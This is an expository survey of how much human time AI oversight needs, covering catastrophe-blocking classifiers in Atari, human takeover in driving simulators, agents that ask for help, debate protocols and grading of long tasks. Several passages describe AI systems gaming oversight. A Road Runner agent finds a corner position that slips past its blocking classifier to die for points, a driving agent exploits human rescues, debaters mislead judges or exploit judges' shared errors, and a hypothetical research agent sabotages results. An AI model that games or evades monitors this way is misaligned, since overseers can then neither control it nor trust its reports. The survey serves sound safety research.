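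In 2023, Meta asked GPT-4 to choose between pairs of answers that its annotators had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4's choices matched the annotators' on 58.6 percent of the pairs, compared with 63.2 percent for the reward model trained on the annotators' labels. Current models are much more capable, and many of those pairs were close calls for people too, so the comparison probably understates what an AI judge can do now. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harmful answers. They also wrote that an AI supervisor must keep pace with the system it supervises and must itself remain aligned with what people intend.

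Checking that condition takes human labels, though far fewer than training does. A random sample of about 1,000 comparisons is enough to estimate how often an AI judge agrees with people to within three percentage points. At two minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work, whether the judge has labeled a million pairs or a billion. But a random sample contains mostly ordinary answers and may include few of the unusual ones that overoptimization produces. A useful check would have to include the latest model's highest-scoring answers, and the people checking them would need to be able to recognize a bad answer that training had made as convincing as possible.

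## Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

Preference labels reach a learning system after it has acted, which is too late if the action did serious damage. Saunders and colleagues wanted to train a system without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a self-driving car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must never hit a pedestrian. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't meet that standard because it learns to avoid an action only after trying it or something very similar.

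### How the blocking worked

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers picked outcomes to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level. A player can avoid all of these by acting differently at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognize imminent danger but didn't need any skill at the game.

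The researchers slowed each game down so that the overseer could check every action in time. When the overseer replaced a catastrophic action with a safe one, the system received a penalty instead of its usual reward. The overseer did this for about 4.5 hours while the software recorded each situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers then trained an image classifier on those records. They could set it to block actions at even a slight sign of danger, then relax it until the system could learn the game. The classifier then did all the blocking while the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

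Systems without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the classifier blocked their actions, the systems caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about a hundred deaths in a million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because the system could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the system found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The classifier misjudged this position, presumably because it looked different from the rest of the game, and the death rate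 rose almost to the level without oversight.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Finding the same problem by watching for longer would have taken a person about 3,600 hours, because the new trick appeared after 800 times as many frames as the person had labeled, and each frame took 0.8 seconds. But the researchers only knew that the classifier needed fixing because the system had already died many times, which would be unacceptable if each death were a real catastrophe.

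Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties alone would be enough. They trained systems that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one, and the catastrophes continued in all three games. In Pong, this happened because the systems forgot what they had learned from the penalties. Once a system avoids the forbidden zone, it stops receiving penalties, and further learning can overwrite the avoidance. Even a system that had mastered Pong attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off both its learning and the randomness in its choices.

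So the classifier has to stay on for as long as the system keeps learning, but it can block actions by more than one system. The Pong classifier blocked every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by systems with different designs, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it. Four hours of labeling therefore covered many training runs. Some coding agents now work similarly, with automatic classifiers replacing most human approvals.

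### The cost of each example of failure

A classifier that has seen only safe actions can't learn what a dangerous one looks like. In most environments, though, a person has to sit through a lot of safe behavior to see one failure. To show what this does to the cost of labeling, Saunders and colleagues split the number of observations in their formula into two factors:

C = t × ρ × N_cat

C is the human time, t is the time a person needs for one observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. The ratio ρ is the number of observations a person reviews for each catastrophic one.

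In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120. Their product was 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Each example of failure took a little over two minutes of watching.

The ratio was that low because a beginner at Pong makes mistakes all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the system had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with a system that already avoided the zone this reliably, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 22 hours each. Someone would have had to watch around the clock for about 110 days, or for more than a year of 40-hour weeks, to teach a classifier one very simple rule.

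Each example of failure therefore takes more human time to collect when the agent is safer. Its developer may still need the examples, because an agent that behaves well in one environment may not behave well in the next. Saunders and colleagues pointed out that faster learning can make this worse, since a system that quickly learns to avoid catastrophes soon stops producing examples of them. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that someone who has seen nothing go wrong for 22 hours will still notice when something does.

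Failures can also be slow to appear because the system takes a long time to reach the places where they happen. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores many rooms, and an overseer might want to stop it from ever walking off a ledge to its death. The learning methods of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. Watching them would take about 2,800 hours at their minimum of a tenth of a second per frame, and 22,000 hours at the speed of the Pong overseer. They concluded that their method, as built, would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more varied.

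The paper suggests several ways to reduce the human time required, most of which act on one part of the formula. A classifier that learns from fewer examples reduces N_cat. A system that seeks out catastrophes early in training, while a person is there to block them, reduces ρ. The person could also take breaks while the system is far from danger, as long as something reliable calls them back.

### Blocking with a model, and taking the wheel

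*Look Before You Leap* (2021) also imitated a human blocker but added a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. The software uses this model to predict the states that would follow an action, and classifiers trained on a person's blocking decisions check those states. This can catch catastrophes that become unavoidable before they are visible, a kind the Atari experiments left out.

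A person who takes over the controls provides more information than one who only blocks actions, because they also show what the system should have done. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person sat at a steering wheel while a system learned to drive in a simulator. The person could take control at any moment by pressing a paddle. Training took 30,000 steps over about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps.

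There were about 30 safety violations, such as collisions, throughout training. A conventional reinforcement learning method that ended up driving about equally well had roughly 2,800 and needed a million steps. Fifty minutes of one person's time is very little for that difference, although the experiment had only three runs, with one driver each.

Li and colleagues got this result only after they penalized the system for actions that made the person take over. The penalty was in proportion to how far the system's action differed from what the person then did. Without the penalty, the system learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the person always rescued it and drove well afterwards, which made this look like a good strategy. When it was tested without a person, that system never reached its destination.

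Intervening less often didn't work well either. In one run, when the person took over rarely and drove for longer each time, the trained system succeeded on only 40 percent of test drives, compared with 83 percent for the main method.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reduced the takeovers further. After 20,000 training steps, its driver was in control 20 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the method of Li and colleagues.

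Takeover rates can be a misleading measure of human time because they leave out the time spent watching. The driver in the 2022 experiment had to follow the road for all 50 minutes, and would have had to even with half as many takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to physical robots, observes that earlier takeover systems generally left the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and work out the correction. Its system gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a backup. How many hours this saves depends on what the backup role requires, since an operator who must be ready to react within a second still has to watch the robot.

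The driving experiments also didn't produce a blocker to take over from the human supervisor. Once the person stopped supervising, the system trained by Li and colleagues averaged 0.79 violations per test drive, about five times the human expert's 0.16. Human supervision had made training much safer, but the finished system would still need some kind of supervision.

### Labeling imagined behavior

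When real failures are rare and dangerous, a developer can show people imaginary ones instead. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method for this called ReQueST. The software learns how the environment works from recorded behavior, then generates imaginary sequences in which a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. These labels are used to train a reward model before the agent uses it to choose actions.

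The software generates four types of sequence: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those unlike anything labeled so far, those the reward model scores very high, and those it scores very low. The high-scoring sequences can reveal behavior the model overrates, and the low-scoring ones provide the examples of danger that the Pong overseer had to wait for. In the cost formula, ρ no longer depends on how often the agent fails.

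Reddy and colleagues tested this on a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training, the agent started in the opposite corner and rarely came near the trap. Reward models trained on its real behavior never learned to detect the trap, and agents using those models failed 75 percent of the time when they later started next to it. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

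All the labels in these experiments came from simulated users who were never wrong or confused, so the experiments don't measure how long a person would take to label. That matters because, as the researchers noted, unusual imagined sequences can be hard for a person to interpret. In a car racing game, the method worked best when they kept the sequences realistic.

ReQueST also needs data to learn about the environment. Reddy and colleagues collected it through random exploration, which can be dangerous, though developers could reuse the resulting model for many tasks. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extended the method to three-dimensional environments and reported about a tenth of the unsafe behavior that reinforcement learning typically requires. Unsafe behavior could fall close to zero if people can avoid it while providing the initial recordings and can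 recognize an unsafe state when they see one.

### Agents that ask for help

An overseer wouldn't have to watch at all if the agent knew when to ask for help. Theorists have studied how often it would need to ask, and whether it would ask less often with experience. They look for a total number of requests that grows more slowly than the number of decisions. For example, an agent might ask 1,000 times in its first 10,000 decisions (10 percent) and 10,000 times in its first million (1 percent).

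Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an agent that tries to act as a particular person would. It starts with a large collection of models of that person and gives more weight to the ones that predict the person's choices well. For each available action, it takes the lowest probability given by any model it still considers plausible. It adds these up and asks the person with whatever probability is left over, so if the sum is 0.7, it asks 30 percent of the time. The sum is nearly 1 when the models agree, so the agent usually acts alone, and well below 1 when they disagree, so it asks more often.

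Cohen and colleagues proved that these requests become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

where A is the number of available actions, w is the weight the agent gave to the correct model at the start, and α is the cutoff that determines which models count as plausible. Because the sum is finite, θ can't stay high forever. It also follows that the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3).

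In a toy example, the agent learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. That is 1.5 percent of all steps but about 4 percent of client requests, because most steps contained no request.

The proven limit is far weaker than this. With the example's cutoff and equal starting weights for its half-million models, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁵⁰ requests. An agent could ask at every step for as long as it ran and never reach that limit. The theorem shows that requests eventually become rare, but it can't be used to plan staffing.

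In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first proved that, in general, an agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than time is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor (the person it asks) never would. They divided the possible situations into many small groups, with the right action in each group unrelated to the right action in the others. The agent can't ask about every group, so it often has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a tiny risk, but over enough decisions a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

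They then identified conditions under which asking does work. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalization:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's action in that situation, and L is a constant. The agent adds only a little risk by using advice from a situation x′ that closely resembles x.

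The resulting agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar situations. It asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is considering. It also asks at random occasionally, to keep learning. Over a long enough run, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks go to zero.

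*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole tasks, in which one action affects which situations come next and some mistakes are permanent. Here the agent must also do the task nearly as well as the mentor, without ever starting over.

In both papers, the limit on queries depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. For a million decisions, this gives the following shares:

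| Dimensions (n) | Share of decisions with a query, 2024 limit | Share of decisions with a query, 2025 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share under the 2025 limit falls to 10 percent only after 10²² decisions. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues describe the growth in queries as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and consider the algorithm unready for practical use. The agent learns only from its queries, so it needs advice across the whole range of possible situations, which grows enormously with each added dimension. The researchers expect that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

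### Where the assumptions fail

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can be just as careless. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI there if no such mentor exists. The people who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did not meet that standard. Plaut and colleagues' model also assumes that the mentor never tires, so the ten-thousandth answer is as good as the first.

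The agent must also recognize when a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the distance between situations perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. In their example, a 3-millimeter spot and a 3.1-millimeter spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. But if the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimeters, an agent that compared only sizes would treat two very different cases as alike. Such jumps are common in computer commands, where changing one character can delete a different folder.

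Cohen and colleagues don't need a measure of similarity, but they assume that one of the agent's starting models describes the person exactly. They admit this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong.

In Road Runner, the bird's new position in the corner looked quite different from the training data, so an agent with a good detector for unfamiliar situations might have asked for help there. Saunders and colleagues warned that software that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. This is nearly as hard as recognizing the catastrophe itself, though the software can raise many false alarms if people have time to answer them.

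The theorems count the queries a mentor answers but not the time the mentor spends waiting for them. Saunders and colleagues suggested that for some tasks the software could hold a suspicious action until a person had time to judge it, so that one person could answer queries from many agents. But a car in traffic can't wait for an answer, so its mentor has to be paying attention before the query arrives.

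## Judging debates between AI systems

*AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposes debate as a way for people to judge AI systems' answers to questions they can't answer unaided. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, a developer can use a system's answers without running any debates.

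Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a system that makes false claims in training will keep losing, so both systems should learn to be honest.

### One path through the argument

The full argument for an answer may be far too long for anyone to read. In a debate, the judge reads only the part that the two sides dispute. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that eight invoices add up to $800, when the true total is $700. The other debater, Bob, disputes this. Alice then has to give a subtotal for each half of the invoices, and Bob picks the half to dispute next. They continue until they reach a single invoice:

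```
Invoices 1-8: $800                 Bob disputes this
├── Invoices 1-4: $400
└── Invoices 5-8: $400             Bob disputes this
    ├── Invoices 5-6: $300         Bob disputes this
    │   ├── Invoice 5: $200        the judge looks: it is for $100
    │   └── Invoice 6: $100
    └── Invoices 7-8: $100
```

The whole argument has 15 claims, one for each invoice and each group of invoices. The judge sees seven of these claims, checks three additions and looks at one invoice.

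If Alice's total is false, either one of her two subtotals is false or they visibly don't add up to the total, so Bob always has something to dispute. If the total is correct, Alice can give correct figures at every level, and Bob ends up disputing a correct invoice. The judge can therefore check the total for all eight invoices by checking just one, as long as Bob is able to find the error. The debate would take ten rounds with 1,024 invoices and 20 with about a million.

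*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The two systems trace the function step by step until they disagree about a library it uses, and then about which version of the library the company has installed. A person can check the version quickly without reading the rest of the code.

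A debate should end when one of the debaters no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and the judge shouldn't stop it earlier just because one side seems right. In an example from *AI safety via debate*, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong.

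### How many human judgments the theorems require

Irving and his coauthors proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge limited to fairly short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a similar debate to prove that the judge needs to read at most 23 bits for a circuit of about a million logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate and three more for its output and its two inputs. No method can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input.

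In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied work that depends on human judgment at many points, such as drafting a contract. In their model, the debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say about each point. Only the judge asks real people, so the amount of human time needed depends only on the judge's questions.

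Alice writes out every step of the work, Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, this takes at most one human judgment, however many steps the work has. "Doubly efficient" means that the method also limits the honest debater's computation to slightly more than the work itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

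People don't always agree, so the paper includes a second version. One of its examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and gives a 75 percent probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75 percent. The number of human judgments this takes is

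r = 192 × d² × ln 100, where d = 150 × K

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to people's judgments. If K is 1, changing the probability that people answer "yes" by one percentage point on every question changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most one point.

With K at 1, the formula gives about 20 million human judgments of the same question, which would take about 330,000 hours at one minute each. Doubling K quadruples the number. Proofs of this kind often use much larger constants than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But measuring opinion precisely takes many judgments whatever the constants are. The judge has to notice when Alice's probability is off by a sixth of a percentage point, which would take about 350,000 answers by ordinary polling arithmetic. With 100 raters, the margin of error is more than eight percentage points.

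The paper calls the number of judgments constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the work. But it grows with the square of K, and in the worst case K is proportional to the number of steps. In that case, the protocol needs more human judgments than checking every step once. Even ignoring the large constants, it saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for a task with 10,000 steps. One debate also guarantees only a 60 percent chance of the right verdict, so a developer who wants more certainty has to repeat it.

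The theorems count the judgments a human must make but don't measure how long each one takes. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might end with the judge checking a single inference about unfamiliar concepts. Irving and his coauthors thought a person with basic mathematical knowledge could often check such an inference by its logic alone, but they left this as an open question for experiments.

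### Flaws that neither side can find

In these protocols, Bob has to find the mistake, which is sometimes practically impossible. Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these claims is false, but identifying it would mean factoring the number, which can be too hard for any computer. He has to guess and will probably lose, even though both debaters know Alice is wrong.

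Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in early debate experiments. The 2023 protocol avoids it by making Alice write out the whole argument in a form people could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining why every piece of the code works.

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still have Alice break the argument into parts but give Bob an easier job. Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks one estimate, says whether it is too high or too low, and has to defend that by breaking the claim down further. In the example of the large number, Bob can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice, who doesn't know where the factor is either, can't show that any of these estimates is far off. A person answers one question, in the last round, and the protocol compares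 the answer with Bob's final estimate.

The number of debates needed for training depends on ρ (rho), which measures how easily errors in the parts change the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. For an argument with d levels and q parts at each level, developers would need about ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal, compared with q^d if Bob challenged parts at random. With five parts per level and six levels, random challenges would take about 15,600 debates, and a ρ of 2 would reduce that to 64.

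A low ρ requires an argument that would still hold if some of its evidence were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, where a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. In a mathematical proof every step has to hold, so ρ is equal to q and the saving disappears. They suggest leaving such claims to proof-checking software. Their protocol rejects an argument that is too fragile even if it is true, which is safe but limits what debate can settle. The condition is also easy to define incorrectly. An earlier version of the paper defined it differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in 2026.

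Neither protocol accounts for a judge who is consistently wrong. The theorems treat the human answer as the truth when each question has one fixed answer, and the average answer as the truth when answers vary. In the second case, if 80 percent of people wrongly call a study sound, 80 percent is the correct estimate for Alice to give. The last round of prover-estimator debate relies on human judgment in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which also aims to use few human judgments, keeps this assumption.

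### What judges did in experiments

Two early experiments tested debate on hard reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had checked against the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, who acted as both debaters and judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and hired people to judge.

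Both compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 participants, who also debated | 21, selected from 30 recruits |
| Debaters | People | Language models |
| Length of a debate | About 1,000 words on average | Up to 900 words |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% |
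| Accuracy with consultancy | 74% | 78% |

Judges in the second experiment were right 60 percent of the time when they had only the question and the two possible answers. The experiment used 200 questions with human judges and took them more than a thousand hours. If the 21 selected judges did all the work, they averaged about 48 hours each.

A 900-word debate takes a little under four minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words per minute. This is a minimum, because judges also needed time to weigh the arguments. The stories Michael and colleagues used averaged about 5,000 words, or about 20 minutes of reading. In an earlier test, people who had read the full story answered hard questions of this kind with 89 percent accuracy. Judges who read only debates were nearly as accurate with about a fifth of the reading.

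Judges also lost accuracy by ending debates early. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate and deducted a small amount from their score for each extra round. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

How debate's accuracy changes as AI systems improve matters more than its accuracy today. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no difference between debate and consultancy. A few months later, Khan and colleagues had their models write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. The judges in this part of the experiment were language models. They became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more. More persuasive consultants,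 however, made the judges less accurate.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, though, because its adviser is designed to lie half the time. A person today could instead ask a capable model for its honest opinion, an option that *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls open consultancy. The paper compared other methods of assisting human judges with open consultancy in two studies, and none did better overall. The researchers also knew of no public experiment in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. When a model is usually right and tries to help, trusting it works well and takes little time. The case for debate rests on the danger that models might deliberately mislead people, which Michael and colleagues chose their baseline to represent.

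These experiments also differ from the theorems. Judges read the whole debate instead of ruling on one final point, so the results don't show whether people can reach a reliable verdict by checking a single step. The debaters' advantage was access to the story, not greater intelligence. Checked quotations also gave judges firm evidence that they wouldn't have when two systems argue about a question such as the long-term effects of a policy.

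### From one verdict to a training run

The theorems limit the number of human judgments in each debate, but training a system takes many debates. At four minutes each, judging a million debates would take about 67,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. At that rate, the thousand hours that Khan and colleagues used would be enough to judge about 15,000 debates.

Irving and his coauthors therefore planned to train a model on human verdicts and have it judge most of the debates, much as a reward model replaces people who compare clips. They expected this to take less data than training the debaters, since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. A developer can test the judge model by showing the same debates to people.

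Experiments with model judges have had mixed results. When Khan and colleagues used language models as judges, the models were 76 percent accurate with debate, 12 points below the human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked at training more directly and found that a weaker model gave better reward labels to a stronger model's answers after hearing a critic. It also describes earlier experiments in which debate outperformed other oversight methods but succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

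The choice of judge model matters too. In one test from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Like any reward model, a judge model can fail because debaters trained against it will find arguments it overrates. An opponent gains by pointing out these arguments, which should make debate more robust than scoring answers one at a time, but only if the judge model understands the objection. Developers would still need people to judge a sample of the latest debates throughout training.

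*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, shows where human judgment would fit into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular use. The paper's case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, that skill makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the company can tolerate some errors.

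The second claim depends on good human judges, since winning debates is a sign of honesty only if verdicts usually favor the truth. The third relies on training that continues while the agent works, so the need for verdicts doesn't end at release. The fourth reduces the burden somewhat, because judges don't have to be right every time if no single false result can do great damage. None of the four claims specifies how many hours of judging it would require, which depends mainly on how often the judge model needs new human verdicts.

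### Errors that judges share

Human judges were wrong in 16 percent of debates in one of the early experiments and 12 percent in the other. If these errors are random, a developer can reduce them by paying for more judges. When each judge independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority of 11 judges is right about 92 percent of the time, but 11 judges need 11 times as many hours as one.

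Adding judges doesn't help when people make the same mistake. If a misconception leaves each judge with a 30 percent chance of being right, the majority of a panel of 11 is right about 8 percent of the time, and a larger panel does worse. Training can also make a rare misconception common in debates. Suppose people are reliably wrong about 1 percent of the questions a debate could end on. A debater that ended on a random question would benefit in one debate out of a hundred, but with training it could learn to steer toward those questions whenever it needed to win.

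Irving and his coauthors pointed out in 2018 that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debater can exploit this. They suggested that developers could select better judges, train them, give them better instructions, or avoid using debate on subjects that people judge badly. They added that the opposing debater can also argue against a judge's prejudice, though this helps only if prejudices are easier to reduce than to strengthen.

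Some recent evidence supports that reply. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports on 448 debates in which people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Judges averaged 8.8 debates each, so about 50 people took part. Both groups were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, though the mainstream group benefited more. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when a single adviser argued against what they already believed.

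In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged expert-level questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and debate helped them correct mistaken answers. Debate may still leave some shared errors uncorrected, and a judge model trained on human verdicts would learn those errors too.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) takes a mathematical approach to checking a single AI system's work without an opponent. Its methods apply when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. They could suit a conclusion drawn from hundreds of studies, but not a contract in which one badly worded clause costs a company millions.

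In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they hope future protocols will reduce. Finding these errors will also take human time. The researchers in these experiments knew when judges were wrong because they had chosen questions with known answers. For harder questions, a developer might have to pay experts to spend days rechecking a sample of cases that ordinary judges had decided in minutes.

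## Grading work that takes hours or days

Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons that took three to five seconds each, for a total of 35 to 58 minutes. If each comparison had taken an hour, they would have taken 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work for one person. An hour is realistic for much of the work people now give AI systems, such as reports, financial analyses and research code.

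### Comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems with professionals in 44 occupations, including accounting, law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs and supplied finished work for each. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the professional's work against a model's without being told which was which. They may sometimes have guessed, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

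The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public took professionals an average of 404 minutes each. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, and the average over all comparisons was more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, these would take one person about a year of full-time work, and OpenAI tested seven models.

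Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out when using a model saves time despite the need for review. Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time to do the task by hand, and w is the probability that the model's work is good enough. They set w to the share of comparisons that the model won.

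If a task takes 404 minutes and reviewing the model's work takes 109, the model must win more than 27 percent of its comparisons to save any time, even if it works instantly. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent, so using it this way would take a professional longer than working alone. GPT-5 won 39 percent and worked 90 times as fast as a person, but the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone. Even a model that always won could make the process at most 3.7 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes.

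This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because reviewers probably get faster with practice and a professional might accept work that lost a comparison. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar." But they rated about 3 percent of it catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud, and the formula leaves out the harm from using such work.

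### Breaking the work into small questions

Experts can grade a long piece of work more consistently if someone has already written down what to look for. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each replication takes an expert at least several days.

For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a rubric. The rubric divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in yes-or-no questions. One question might be whether the recorded scores show that removing a particular component makes the method worse. The final grade is a weighted average of the answers.

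Starace and colleagues kept dividing each rubric into smaller questions until they thought an expert who knew the paper could answer each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 questions, or about 416 per paper. At 15 minutes each, grading one attempt would take 104 hours. In early trials, experts took tens of hours per paper. At 20 hours each, people would have needed almost 13,000 hours to grade the project's 646 AI agent runs.

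The researchers therefore had a language model answer the questions, which cost about $66 per attempt. Most of the human time went into the rubrics. An expert needed several full days to write each one, and several weeks passed between the first reading of a paper and final approval of its rubric. Assuming 40 hours per rubric, the full set took 800 hours, or a little over an hour per run. Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, so hiring more writers might not produce many more rubrics.

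The rubrics give credit for code that appears correct, for code that runs, and for results that match the paper. A cheaper version of the test grades the agent's code without running it, which lowers the cost of the model judge to about $10. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent on this version and 24.4 percent on the full one, and scores on the two versions are only weakly correlated. An agent's code could look right to the judge without producing the right results.

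### Grading the result or each step

A mathematical solution can contain bad reasoning and still end with the correct answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome grading labels only the final answer, while step grading labels each line of the solution.

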